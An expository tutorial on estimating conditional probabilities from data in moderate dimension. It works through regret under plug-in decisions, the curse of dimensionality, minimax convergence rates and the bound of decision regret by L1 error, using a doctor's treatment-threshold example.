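# Estimating conditional probabilities in moderate dimension: how much data it takes and what the errors cost in decisions

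## Conditional probabilities, estimation error and regret

A conditional probability is the probability of an event given some known facts. An insurer wants the chance of a claim given a driver's age and record, and a doctor wants the chance that a patient will die given age, blood pressure and pulse. Statisticians estimate these probabilities from past cases, which gets harder as the number of known facts grows, because fewer past cases closely resemble the new one. People usually act on the estimate, and a wrong one can lead to a worse action than the true probability would have. The subject therefore draws on statistics to measure the error and on decision theory to measure how much it worsens decisions.

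Most of the definitions below use the example of a doctor who has a drug that prevents some deaths from an illness but is itself dangerous. She gives it to a patient only if the patient's risk of dying without it exceeds a threshold.

### Features, samples and estimators

The features, written together as x, are the facts the doctor knows about a patient, and the dimension, d, is the number of features. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives a typical case, in which death from coronary heart disease within thirty years is predicted from six features: sex, age, body mass index, cholesterol, and diastolic and systolic blood pressure. The data covered 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 1,403 died of the disease in that time. "Moderate dimension" here means roughly 5 to 50 features, so this case is at the low end.

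The conditional probability η(x) is the fraction of all untreated patients with features x, past and future, who die. A medical record contains only a patient's features and a 1 for death or a 0 for survival, so the doctor has to estimate η(x) from many records. This is a regression problem, which means estimating an average outcome as a function of x. Györfi (2018) proves in *Nonparametric Decisions* that the function with the smallest average squared distance from the outcomes is the conditional average, which for a 0-or-1 outcome is η(x). If η(x) = 0.12, even a forecaster who knows η(x) exactly has an average squared error of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11, because some of these patients die and others live. More data can bring the estimate closer to η(x) but cannot reduce this remaining error.

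The sample is the set of n past cases, which the usual theory assumes come independently from the same population as the new patient. An estimator is a rule that turns any sample into an estimate of η(x). The simplest one reports the fraction who died among past patients with the same features. For example, three deaths among 25 such patients give an estimate of 0.12. Another 25 patients would probably have given a different number, so the estimate is random. Friedman's *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality* (1997) uses the standard division of an estimate's expected squared error into variance and squared bias. The variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample, and the bias is the gap between its average over samples and the true η(x).

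The two parts of the error trade off against each other. In a simulation with 200 points and a single feature between −1 and 1, Györfi divided the range into intervals and estimated the outcome in each by averaging its points. With intervals of width 0.03, which held about three points each, the squared error was 0.062. At width 0.5 it was still 0.013, because each interval averaged dissimilar points. At width 0.1 it fell to 0.0036.

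### Measuring the error

The main yardstick here is the L1 error. For one patient, take the absolute difference between the estimated and the true probability of each outcome, and add these up over the outcomes. Then average over patients as they occur in the population. With only two outcomes, an estimate that puts death 0.06 too low must put survival 0.06 too high, so

L1 error = 2 × average of |η̂(x) − η(x)|,

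where η̂(x) is the estimate. Half the L1 distance between two distributions has its own name, total variation distance. Because the L1 error is an average over the population, a bad estimate for a rare kind of patient adds little to it.

Squared error averages (η̂(x) − η(x))², so one miss of 0.2 counts as much as four misses of 0.1, rather than two as under L1 error. Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of true to estimated probability, weighting outcomes by their true probabilities. It is infinite if the forecaster assigns zero probability to something that can happen.

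All three compare the estimate with η(x), which nobody observes. In practice people score forecasts against outcomes, for instance with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the 0 or 1 that followed. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* objects to using this score to judge whether a forecast is useful to a doctor. A forecast's usefulness also depends on what the doctor will do with it.

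### Utility, plug-in decisions and regret

A utility is a number for how good a result is. Let the doctor give survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, so that expected utility is simply the chance of survival. Suppose that the drug prevents a quarter of the deaths that would otherwise occur, and that it kills 2 in every 100 patients who take it. Then

- without the drug, expected utility is 1 − η(x);
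- with the drug, it is 1 − 0.75 η(x) − 0.02.

The drug's advantage is 0.25 η(x) − 0.02, which is positive when η(x) is above 0.08. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the general rule for cases like this one, where η(x) is the risk of the outcome that treatment prevents. The threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk, here 0.02/0.25.

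The older rule in medicine is due to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, and it puts the threshold at 1/(1 + B/H). B is the gain from treating someone who needs it, and H is the loss from treating someone who does not. In the example B is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 and H is 0.02, and the rule again gives 0.08. The two agree only because the utilities here describe a patient who would die untreated and a patient who would not, separately. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that a doctor who puts the risk of death into the utilities as well as into the probability counts it twice. (If she can order a test first, there are two thresholds, one for testing and one for treating, as *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out. This doctor has no test.)

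A treatment threshold reflects a value judgment. A threshold of 8% implies that failing to treat a patient who needs the drug is 11.5 times as bad as treating one who does not, and a threshold of 5% implies that it is 19 times as bad. Patients weigh these harms differently. Under the formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues, someone who minds a death from the drug twice as much as a death from the illness has a threshold of 16% for the same drug and trial results.

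The doctor does not know η(x), so she acts as if her estimate were the true value. Statisticians call this a plug-in decision, and the economist Charles Manski calls it as-if optimization. Regret is the expected utility that an action loses compared with the best action under the true probabilities. If a patient's true risk is 12% but the estimate is 6%, the doctor withholds the drug because the estimate is below the 8% threshold, and the patient survives with probability 0.88. With the drug, the probability would have been 1 − 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.89. The regret is 0.01, or one avoidable death per hundred such patients.

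If the estimate is 30% instead, the error triples from 0.06 to 0.18, but the regret is zero because the doctor treats the patient, which is the right decision when the true probability is 12%. Friedman built his paper on the observation that, for a decision with two options, all that matters about the estimate is which side of the threshold it falls on. Regret is always small when the estimation error is small, and it can be small even when the error is large.

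### Two ways to take a maximum

The regret of 0.01 applies to one doctor with one drug and one patient. A forecaster who wants a guarantee needs to know the worst case, which can be defined in two quite different ways, both called maximum regret.

One way is to hold the truth and the estimate fixed and vary the user. Suppose a second doctor receives the same 6% forecast for the same patient, but has a drug that prevents every death from the illness and kills 6.5 in every 100 people who take it. His threshold is 6.5%, so he also withholds treatment. His patient survives with probability 0.88 instead of the 0.935 that treatment would have given, so his regret is 0.055, more than five times the first doctor's. An estimate's maximum regret over decision problems is the largest regret it can cause any user whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is the natural measure for someone who publishes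 a forecast without knowing who will use it, and the L1 error bounds it from above.

The other way is to hold the user fixed and vary the truth. Suppose the first doctor has records of 25 untreated patients with the same features as the new one. She gives the drug if more than 8% of them died, which means three or more deaths. If the true risk is 12%, a sample of 25 will contain two or fewer deaths about 41% of the time. In those cases she withholds the drug and loses 0.01, so her expected regret over possible samples is about 0.004.

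The same calculation works for every other true risk. Just above 8%, her mistakes are frequent but each adds almost no regret. At 30%, a mistake would carry a regret of 0.055, but fewer than one sample in a hundred would mislead her. The expected regret peaks at about 0.0045, near a true risk of 14%. That peak is the maximum regret over states, where a "state" is one of the possible truths. It describes a method (collect 25 records, then apply this rule) in a decision whose stakes are known, whereas maximum regret over decision problems describes a single estimate whose users are unknown.

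### The curse of dimensionality

The example assumed for simplicity that 25 records had the same features. A hospital might have that many with one or two features, but almost certainly not with ten. If each of ten features is divided into low, middle and high bands, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, or cells. If the 4,658 people in the Framingham data were sorted into these cells, at least 92% of the cells would be empty. Putting 25 patients in every cell would take about 1.5 million patients, even if they were spread evenly. With twenty features there are about 3.5 billion cells.

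Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. The phrase comes from Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions step by step. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, traces it to the preface of a 1956 technical report. According to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020), Bellman used it as a heading for the computational difficulties of optimizing over many variables at once. A search over a grid with ten points along each of ten axes has to visit ten billion points. The arithmetic is the same as with the patients, but the shortage there is of data rather than computing time.

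Using the nearest past patients instead of cells has the same problem. Suppose that each feature is spread evenly over its range, independently of the others. Ellis calculates that in ten dimensions, a cube holding half of the data has to span 93% of the range of every feature. By the same formula, a cube holding just 1% of the patients has to span 63% of every range. The "similar" patients in it may differ by more than half the full range of age and of every other feature.

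Real patients are not spread evenly across the cells. Older people tend to have higher blood pressure, for example, so many cells contain hardly anyone, and the effective number of dimensions may be smaller than the number of features. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* reviews problems that get easier as dimension rises, a "blessing of dimensionality", but estimating an arbitrary conditional probability is not one of them.

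### Smoothness and minimax rates

Past cases that differ from a new patient can help estimate that patient's risk only if we assume some link between patients. The usual assumption is smoothness, which means that a small change in features such as age and blood pressure changes the risk of death, η, only a little. The exponent β measures how smooth η is. When β = 1, a small change in the features changes η by at most a constant times the size of that change. When β = 2, the slope of η also changes gradually. A hospital rule that changed everyone's care on their 65th birthday would make the risk jump at that age and break the assumption there.

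Smoothness lets the forecaster borrow from neighbours, and the question becomes how well anyone can do with n cases. The minimax rate is the standard answer. For each estimator, find the η in the assumed class, say all landscapes below a certain steepness, for which its expected error is largest. Then look for the estimator whose largest error is smallest. The error that remains typically shrinks like

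C × n^(−r),

where C is a constant and the exponent r is the rate. No method can beat that exponent over the whole class, including methods that nobody has yet invented. This makes the result much stronger than a report that some particular algorithm did badly.

The rate is for the worst conditional probability function in the class, so a doctor may face a much easier problem, for instance if only two of her ten features matter. The guarantee does not apply if the true function lies outside the class.

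The constant C that multiplies the rate matters as well. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone proved that the worst-case squared error falls like n^(−2β/(2β+d)). *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) uses this rate to calculate that, with 10,000 cases and β = 2, a typical error of 0.1 is attainable in up to four dimensions, while a typical error of 0.01 is out of reach even in one. That calculation assumes C is 1. If C were 10, the limit for an error of 0.1 would drop from four dimensions to one, and if C were 0.1 it would rise to twelve. The rate is therefore a good guide to how much worse the error gets as features are added, but not to whether a particular hospital has enough records.

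A rate for the estimation error also doesn't determine how much worse the doctor's decision will be. An error of 0.18 did her patient no harm, while an error of 0.06 lowered the patient's chance of survival by one percentage point. A forecaster with ten or thirty features needs to know how many past cases it takes before acting on the estimated probability is nearly as good as acting on the true one.

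## Estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event by averaging similar cases

The number of past cases a forecaster needs is easiest to work out for a yes-or-no event, such as death within a year, when the features are tidy. Suppose that she has rescaled each of the d features to run from 0 to 1, so that every patient is a point in the unit cube (a square, if there are two features). Suppose also that patients spread evenly over the cube, and that η has smoothness β = 1. There is then a number L, the Lipschitz constant, for which any two patients x and x′ satisfy

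|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L × (the largest difference between x and x′ in any one feature).

If L = 1, two patients who differ by at most a tenth of the range in every feature have risks within 0.1 of each other. This is a demanding condition when there are many features, because it limits their combined effect. If each of ten features could by itself raise the risk by 0.1 over a tenth of its range, L could be as large as 10.

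### Cells, bias and noise

The forecaster cuts the range of each feature into equal bands of width h, which divides the cube into (1/h)^d cells. For a new patient, she finds the patient's cell and reports the fraction of past patients in it who died. If the cell is empty, she reports 0.5. Statisticians call this a partitioning or histogram estimate. Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions*, traces it to John Tukey, who introduced it in 1947 as the "regressogram".

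*Plug-in Rules and the Histogram Classifier* (Nowak, 2009) bounds the error by comparing both the estimate η̂(x) and the truth η(x) with η̄(x), the average of η over the cell. The estimate differs from this average because the sample is finite, and that gap is the noise. The average differs from the truth because the patients in a cell are not all alike, and that gap is the bias. The total error is at most the sum of the two.

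The bound on the bias depends only on the size of the cell. Two patients in the same cell differ by at most h in every feature, so their risks differ by at most Lh, and so the cell's average risk is within Lh of each patient's risk.

The noise depends on how many past patients the cell contains. If there are k of them, each died with probability η̄, and the number of deaths follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. The standard deviation of the fraction who died is √(η̄(1 − η̄)/k). This is largest when η̄ = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2√k), and the average absolute error is never larger than the standard deviation. A cell has volume h^d, so on average it contains nh^d of the n past patients. Putting this in place of k gives

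average of |η̂(x) − η(x)| ≤ Lh + 1/(2√(nh^d)), approximately.

The bound is approximate because the number of patients varies from cell to cell and some cells may be empty. This matters little once the average cell holds a dozen or more patients. With an average of 17, a given cell is empty about once in 24 million samples.

Narrower bands reduce the bias but increase the noise, and the noise grows much faster when there are many features. Halving h halves the bias. It also divides the number of patients per cell by 2^d, which in ten dimensions multiplies the noise by 32. Setting the two terms equal gives

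h = (4L²n)^(−1/(d+2)),

so the best band width, and with it the whole bound, shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)). The L1 error shrinks at the same rate.

The error scales the same way for a kernel estimate, which averages over a neighbourhood centred on the new patient instead of over a fixed cell. Györfi gives a squared bias proportional to h² and a variance proportional to 1/(nh^d) for this method, which are the squares of the two terms above, up to constants.

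For general smoothness β, the error falls like n^(−β/(2β+d)), which is n^(−1/(d+2)) when β = 1. This rate is always slower than n^(−1/2) and gets much slower as d increases (Audibert and Tsybakov 2007, *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*). The error in estimating a single probability, such as a hospital's overall death rate, falls like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data, whereas halving the error in a conditional probability with β = 1 takes 2^(d+2) times the data.

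### How many cases it takes

Suppose L = 1 and the forecaster wants the bias and the noise each to be at most 0.05. She needs h = 0.05, or 20 bands per feature, to limit the bias, and 1/(2√k) = 0.05, or k = 100 patients per cell, to limit the noise. With d features there are 20^d cells, so she needs n = 100 × 20^d patients to guarantee that her forecasts are off by at most 0.1 on average.

An equal split between bias and noise is convenient but takes more patients than necessary. The sum of the two terms is smallest when the noise is 2/d times the bias. With ten features (d = 10), this requires twelve bands per feature and 900 patients per cell, which gives a bias of 0.083 and a noise of 0.017. The table gives the sample size for both splits.

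| Features | Cells, with 20 bands | Cases, equal split | Cases, best split | Growth in n that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 8 times |
| 2 | 400 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 16 times |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3.2 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 128 times |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 4,096 times |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.2 million times |

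A single hospital can supply enough patients for one or two features. Five features would require the medical records of a large country, and ten would require thousands of times as many patients as there are people alive. Increasing L from 1 to 2 halves the required width of the bands and multiplies the required sample by 2^d, which is 1,024 with ten features.

The same formula shows what a forecaster can guarantee with the data she has. With a million cases and ten features, the bound is

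- 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52 with two bands per feature,
- 0.33 + 0.12 = 0.45 with three,
- 0.25 + 0.51 = 0.76 with four.

Dividing each of the ten features into three bands gives the lowest error bound, about 0.45, with 59,049 cells and about 17 patients in each. Always predicting 0.5, without using any data, has an error of at most 0.5, so a million records improve the guarantee only slightly. With 4,658 cases, as in the Framingham data, and six evenly spread features, the bound is at least 0.53 for any number of bands, a weaker guarantee than always predicting 0.5 gives.

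All of these numbers are upper bounds for this one method, and its actual error may be much smaller. The bounds are loose partly because they use a bias of Lh for every patient. If risks within a cell differ by at most Lh, their average distance from the cell's mean is at most Lh/2. Using Lh/2 instead lowers the bound to 0.27 for a million cases and ten features, and to 0.31 for the 4,658 cases. Two bands per feature are now best in both cases.

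The rest depends on the true η. If only one of the ten features matters and the risk rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 along it, the average error with a million cases and three bands is about 0.11.

The assumption that patients spread evenly over the cube is also pessimistic. A cell containing a fraction P of patients adds about P × 1/(2√(nP)), or √P/(2√n), to the average noise. These terms have the largest sum when every cell has the same share of patients. Real patients cluster, so the noise is smaller and a smaller sample is enough. *The curse of dimension in nonparametric regression*, a doctoral thesis, starts from the observation that high-dimensional data often have a simpler structure than their number of features suggests.

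### Why no method has a better rate

Cell averaging is crude, and a cleverer method may reduce the data needed by a large constant factor. But no method can improve the rate, because some functions with β = 1, which the proof constructs, are equally hard for every method.

We again divide the cube into cells of side h, this time to construct the true η rather than to define the forecaster's method. We set η to 0.5 on the cell walls and toss a coin for each cell. Moving from the walls to the centre, η changes with slope L, rising to 0.5 + Lh/2 on heads and falling to 0.5 − Lh/2 on tails. Every function built this way is Lipschitz with constant L, so the forecaster cannot rule any of them out in advance. With 59,049 cells, there are 2^59,049 such functions.

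The forecaster must now use her records to work out which cells have a bump and which have a dent. Only the records within a cell help, because the coin tosses were independent. Suppose a cell contains 100 past patients and a bump raises their average risk from 0.50 to 0.51. The expected number of deaths rises from 50 to 51, but the actual number has a standard deviation of 5, so a forecaster who guesses "bump" when more than half of the patients died is right only about 58% of the time.

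In general, a bump with height proportional to Lh shifts the expected number of deaths among k patients in proportion to kLh, while chance moves the actual number by about √k/2. The sign of the bump therefore cannot be determined reliably when Lh√k is small. Since k is about nh^d, this holds when h is no larger than some constant times n^(−1/(d+2)). The same equation gave the band width that balanced bias against noise.

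When the sign is hidden, no method can avoid some error. At a point where the bump or dent has height φ, the true risk is either 0.5 + φ or 0.5 − φ. The distances from any forecast to these two values add up to at least 2φ, so the forecast is off by at least φ on average over the coin toss. This is true in every cell, so the error averaged over the whole cube and all patterns of coin tosses is at least a fixed fraction of Lh, which is a constant times n^(−1/(d+2)). At least one pattern must therefore give an average error over the cube that is at least this large.

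This argument holds however the forecaster uses the data, so it applies to nearest neighbours and neural networks as well as to cells.

The argument is less precise about constants. In ten dimensions most of a cell's volume lies near its walls, where the bump is low, so the bump's average height is only Lh/22. For a million cases, ten features and L = 1, the calculation with three bands proves that every method has an average error of at least about 0.012 for some η. The upper bound for cell averaging is 0.27, so the best achievable worst-case error is somewhere between the two. The proof does show that a better method can improve on cell averaging only by a constant factor, and would still need about 4,096 times the data for each halving of the error.

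Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, established the rate for regression functions in general, which include the average of a numerical outcome such as length of stay in hospital. His theorem covers several kinds of error:

- For the average absolute error, the optimal rate is n^(−β/(2β+d)), the same as for the square root of the squared error.
- For the largest error anywhere in a fixed region, it is (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)). Protecting the patient with the worst forecast, and not only the average patient, therefore costs just a logarithmic factor.
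- For the slope of η, such as how fast the risk rises with age, the exponent drops to (β − 1)/(2β + d). With β = 2 and ten features, the error in the risk falls like n^(−1/7) but the error in the slope only like n^(−1/14).

Stone assumed bounded features and asked whether that was necessary. *Optimal global rates of convergence* shows that a kernel estimate reaches the same rate with unbounded features if extreme values are rare enough.

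Yang (1999), in *Minimax Nonparametric Classification*, treats conditional probabilities of yes-or-no events specifically, and obtains the rate by counting functions. Choose as many functions as possible from the assumed class so that any two are at least ε apart on average. The logarithm of their number is the metric entropy of the class. For functions with smoothness β it grows like (1/ε)^(d/β), so the number of distinguishable functions is the exponential of an already very large number. One past case supplies at most about ε² units of information for telling apart functions that are ε apart, so n cases supply about nε². The forecaster can pick out the right function to within ε only if

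nε² is at least about (1/ε)^(d/β),

and solving for the smallest such ε gives n^(−β/(2β+d)). Yang proves, under mild conditions on the class, that this is the best rate any estimator can achieve and that some estimator achieves it. He also uses signed bumps around 0.5, a construction he takes from earlier work on density estimation, to show that guessing the outcome correctly can be as hard as estimating its probability.

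Yang's counting method also applies when η is smooth except for a few jumps, such as one that a hospital rule might cause at age 65. Allowing a few jumps at unknown places adds so few functions to the count that the rate stays the same. With cell averaging, only the age band that contains 65 mixes patients from both sides of the jump. That band holds a fraction h of all patients, and a forecast cannot be off by more than 1, so the jump adds at most h to the average error, which is of the same order in h as the ordinary bias, Lh.

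### Why the forecaster has to assume some smoothness

If the forecaster knows nothing about L, the bumps can be arbitrarily steep, so each bump can rise to 1 and each dent can fall to 0, however narrow the cell. We can divide the cube into K cells, with K much larger than n, and toss a coin for each cell to decide whether everyone in it dies or everyone survives. Nearly every new patient will then be in a cell with no past patients, where the true risk is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any forecast for such a patient is wrong by 0.5 on average.

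Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, a textbook from 1996, turn this into a theorem about guessing the outcome. Any rule for guessing from n cases has, for some assignment of outcomes to cells, an error rate of at least

½ × (1 − 1/K)^n.

With a hundred million cases and ten billion cells, the probability of a mistake is 0.495. Someone who knew η would never make a mistake, because the features determine the outcome in this example. Since the number of cells K can be arbitrarily large, no sample size guarantees better accuracy than a coin toss.

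This is consistent with another result in the same book, that guesses based on cell averages approach the best possible error rate for every distribution, as long as the cells shrink (h → 0) and the number of cases per cell grows (nh^d → ∞). Both results hold because the function that defeats a method at n = 1,000 is different from the one that defeats it at n = 1,000,000. For any fixed η, the error above the best possible rate goes to zero as n grows, but no particular speed is guaranteed. Devroye and colleagues prove a sharper form of this: for any guessing method and any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution for which the method's error exceeds the sequence at every sample size, even though perfect guessing is possible.

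Assuming only that η is smooth does not help either. One of the book's exercises is to prove the same theorems for an η that has infinitely many derivatives. A smooth bump can still be arbitrarily narrow and steep, so the forecaster needs a numerical limit on how fast η changes, such as a known value of L.

She cannot get that limit from the records. Devroye and colleagues point out that data alone cannot reveal whether η is, for example, twice differentiable, and conclude that theorems with such conditions have little practical value when the data are the only source of information. This is a fair objection to quoting a rate as if it were a property of a dataset. It has less force in medicine, where doctors know something about η from physiology. They have reason to believe that a patient's risk barely changes when blood pressure rises by one point, so they can put a rough value on L.

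A forecaster can choose the band width by setting aside some of her cases, trying several widths on the rest, and keeping the width whose forecasts best match the outcomes she set aside. Györfi stresses the need for automatic methods of this kind because the best width depends on unknown quantities. Yang shows in a companion paper that a suitable rule for choosing among models comes close to the best rate for several degrees of smoothness at once, so the forecaster does not need to know which one is correct.

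This gives the forecaster a good estimate but doesn't show how good it is. The score on the cases she set aside combines the error in her estimate with the unavoidable uncertainty in the outcomes, and separating the two requires an assumption about η.

### What more smoothness buys

Under the general rate n^(−β/(2β+d)), assuming a larger β can offset the number of features d. Audibert and Tsybakov give the standard definition of this smoothness assumption, known as a Hölder condition. For every point x, the polynomial built from the derivatives of η at x must differ from η by at most L × r^β at distance r from x. The degree of the polynomial is the largest whole number strictly below β. For β = 1, the polynomial is a constant and the condition is the Lipschitz condition. For β = 2, the polynomial is linear, so η must be nearly linear close to x.

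Cell averaging cannot take advantage of extra smoothness in η. A straight line is as smooth as a function can be, but if η rises in a straight line with slope 1, a cell of width 0.1 still gives the same forecast to patients whose risks differ by up to 0.1. The local polynomial estimate, which Audibert and Tsybakov use, instead fits a polynomial to the outcomes of nearby patients, giving closer patients more weight, and reports its value at the new patient's features. The bias then shrinks like h^β rather than h, while the noise is still proportional to 1/√(nh^d). Balancing them gives h of order n^(−1/(2β+d)) and an error of order n^(−β/(2β+d)).

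Suppose that a forecaster with twenty features wants to cut her error to a tenth of its present size. The growth in the sample that this takes depends heavily on β:

| Smoothness β | Rate with 20 features | Growth in n for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/22) | 10^22 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/12) | 10^12 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |

A rate of n^(−1/4) is slow but usable, and reaching it requires β = d/2. With twenty features, that means ten bounded derivatives. The risk must change gradually with the features, its rate of change must also change gradually, and so on up to the tenth derivative, including mixed derivatives across features. A doctor may have good reason to believe that risk does not jump with blood pressure, but it is hard to imagine what reason she could have to believe that the tenth derivatives of risk are bounded.

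Even if the assumption is true, the constant in front of the rate is a serious obstacle. With β = 10 the local polynomial has degree nine, and a degree-nine polynomial in twenty variables has 10,015,005 coefficients. The forecaster therefore needs more than ten million past patients near each new one to determine the polynomial. The rate describes what happens only for much larger samples.

Two other textbooks cover these methods and their proofs in more depth. *A Distribution-free Theory of Nonparametric Regression* (2002), by Györfi, Michael Kohler, Adam Krzyżak and Harro Walk, covers nearly every known estimator, including cells, kernels, nearest neighbours, splines and neural networks. Most of its results on whether the error goes to zero hold for every distribution of the data, and it assumes smoothness where that is needed to show how fast the error shrinks. Alexandre Tsybakov's *Introduction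 to Nonparametric Estimation* (2009) develops local polynomial estimates for a single feature and explains general techniques for proving lower bounds, such as the bump argument.

Assuming a lower effective dimension d is often easier to defend than assuming a higher smoothness β. For example, if the forecaster knew which single feature out of ten determined the risk, she could ignore the other nine, and a million cases would guarantee an average error of about 0.01.

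## One forecast for users with unknown aims: L1 error and maximum regret

A forecaster who publishes probabilities often does not know how people will use them. When a hospital publishes the results it expects from an operation, patients use the numbers to decide whether to have it, insurers to set premiums, and managers to plan beds. These users have different actions to choose from and different utilities, but as long as the utilities lie between 0 and 1, the L1 distance between the forecast and the truth limits what any of them can lose by trusting the forecast.

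Suppose that, for patients with certain features, the hospital's forecast q differs from the true distribution p as follows.

| Result of the operation | Forecast q | Truth p |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Partial recovery | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Death | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The L1 distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the total variation distance is half of that, 0.1.

### Why regret is at most the L1 distance

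One patient gives full recovery a utility of 1, partial recovery 0.5 and death 0, and she values life without the operation at 0.75. Under the forecast, the operation has an expected utility of 0.8, so she accepts it. Under the true probabilities its expected utility is 0.7, so she should have declined, and her regret is 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05.

To bound the regret of every possible user, let a be the action that is best under the forecast, which the user takes, and let b be the action that is best under the truth. Let D(y) be the utility of b minus the utility of a when the outcome is y. For the patient, b is to decline, and D is −0.25 for full recovery, 0.25 for partial recovery and 0.75 for death.

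1. Regret is the expected advantage of b under the truth, Σ p(y) D(y).
2. The user preferred a under the forecast, so Σ q(y) D(y) is zero or negative.
3. Subtracting a number that is zero or negative cannot make the regret smaller, so regret ≤ Σ (p(y) − q(y)) D(y).
4. Two utilities between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so each term in this sum is at most |p(y) − q(y)|. Therefore

regret ≤ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, which is the L1 distance.

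For the patient, the sum in step 2 is −0.05, the sum in step 3 is 0.1, and the final bound is 0.2. The proof holds for any number of actions and any way the forecaster arrived at q.

Some published versions of this inequality have an extra factor of 2. Györfi works with costs instead of utilities and proves that regret is at most 2 × C × L1, where C is the largest cost. He writes the regret as a sum of three differences: the true cost of a minus its forecast cost, the forecast cost of a minus that of b, and the forecast cost of b minus its true cost. The middle difference is never positive, so he drops it and bounds each of the other two by C × L1. If we add those two before bounding them, the costs enter the sum only through the difference between the costs of a and b. That difference is at most C, so the factor of 2 disappears. Györfi also removes the factor in the special case where a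 wrong guess costs 1 and a right one costs nothing.

Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, study classifiers that may return a set of candidate answers, such as several possible diagnoses. They also bound the two terms separately, and get 2 × L1 for utilities between 0 and 1. Palmer and Goldberg, in *PAC Classification based on PAC Estimates of Label Class Distributions* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), keep the terms together and avoid the factor of 2. Their theorem concerns estimates of the distribution of features within each class, such as the blood pressures of patients who died, rather than the probability of each class given the features, but the argument is the same.

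### Why some user can lose at least half of it

A small L1 distance therefore protects every user. To see whether a large one must harm some user, we need an event whose probability differs as much as possible between the forecast and the truth. Györfi proves a 1947 theorem of Henry Scheffé, which shows that the event A containing every outcome with p(y) > q(y) has the largest gap, and that this gap equals the total variation distance. In the hospital's forecast, A is death, and the gap is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

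Some users can lose that much. Consider a user who chooses between a certain payment with utility q(A), here 0.1, and a ticket with utility 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. The ticket is in effect a life insurance policy. Under the forecast both options have an expected utility of 0.1, so she may take the payment. Under the truth the ticket has an expected utility of 0.2, so her regret is 0.1, which equals the total variation distance.

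The two options in the example look equally good to her, so her regret depends on how she breaks the tie. If we raise the payment to 0.101, she strictly prefers it, and her regret is 0.099. We can bring the regret as close to 0.1 as we like by raising the payment by less, so the maximum regret over decision problems (strictly, the least upper bound) is at least the total variation distance, whatever rule users have for breaking ties. The maximum regret therefore lies between half the L1 distance and the full L1 distance.

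For this forecast, the exact maximum regret is about 0.143. In the worst problem, b has the largest possible advantage over a on the outcomes whose true probability is highest relative to the forecast, here death and partial recovery. On full recovery, b is worse than a by 3/7, just enough to leave the user indifferent under the forecast. Her regret is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 × 3/7.

### The exact value for a yes-or-no event

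With two outcomes, the maximum has a simple formula. Let p and q now be the true and forecast probabilities of the event, with p > q. Let D₁ be the advantage of b over a if the event happens, and D₀ its advantage if it does not.

The worst user must be exactly indifferent under the forecast. If she strictly preferred a, we could raise one of the utilities slightly in favour of b without changing her action, and her regret would go up. Indifference means that q D₁ + (1 − q) D₀ = 0, so

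D₁ = (1 − q)s and D₀ = −qs,

where s = D₁ − D₀ measures the stakes. Her regret is then

p(1 − q)s − (1 − p)qs = (p − q)s.

Neither D₁ nor D₀ can be larger than 1 in absolute value, so s can be at most 1/max(q, 1 − q). When p is smaller than q, the same argument works with the event and its opposite exchanged. In both cases

maximum regret = |p − q| / max(q, 1 − q).

The table compares it with the two general limits.

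| Forecast q | Truth p | Half the L1 distance | Maximum regret | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6% | 12% | 0.06 | 0.064 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 12% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

When the forecast is q = 0.5 and the true probability is p = 0.6, the user with the largest regret is one who guesses whether the event will happen and gets 1 for being right. The forecast leaves her indifferent, so she may guess "no" and be right 40% of the time instead of 60%. Her regret is then 0.2, which equals the upper limit, so the general bound cannot be improved by a constant factor. Palmer and Goldberg use the same kind of example, with every estimate just on the wrong side of one half, to show that their theorem is nearly tight.

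At q = 0 and p = 0.1, the user with the largest regret chooses between getting nothing and getting 1 if the event happens. A forecast of zero makes these options look equally good, and if she takes nothing she loses 0.1 on average. Again, adding a tiny payment for taking nothing breaks the tie and changes the regret by the same amount.

The last two rows show the two forecasts for the patient with a true risk of 12%. With the 6% forecast, the second doctor's regret of 0.055 was close to the maximum. With the 30% forecast, the first doctor lost nothing, but a user with a threshold just below 30% and the highest possible stakes would have lost about 0.26. The user with the largest regret always has a threshold at the forecast, where even a small error can lead to the wrong action.

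### Averaging over patients

So far the patients all had the same features, but a forecaster who publishes η̂(x) for every x wants to limit the average regret over the population. The inequality holds at each x, so average regret is at most the L1 error. How close average regret can come to that limit depends on whether the decision problem may change with x.

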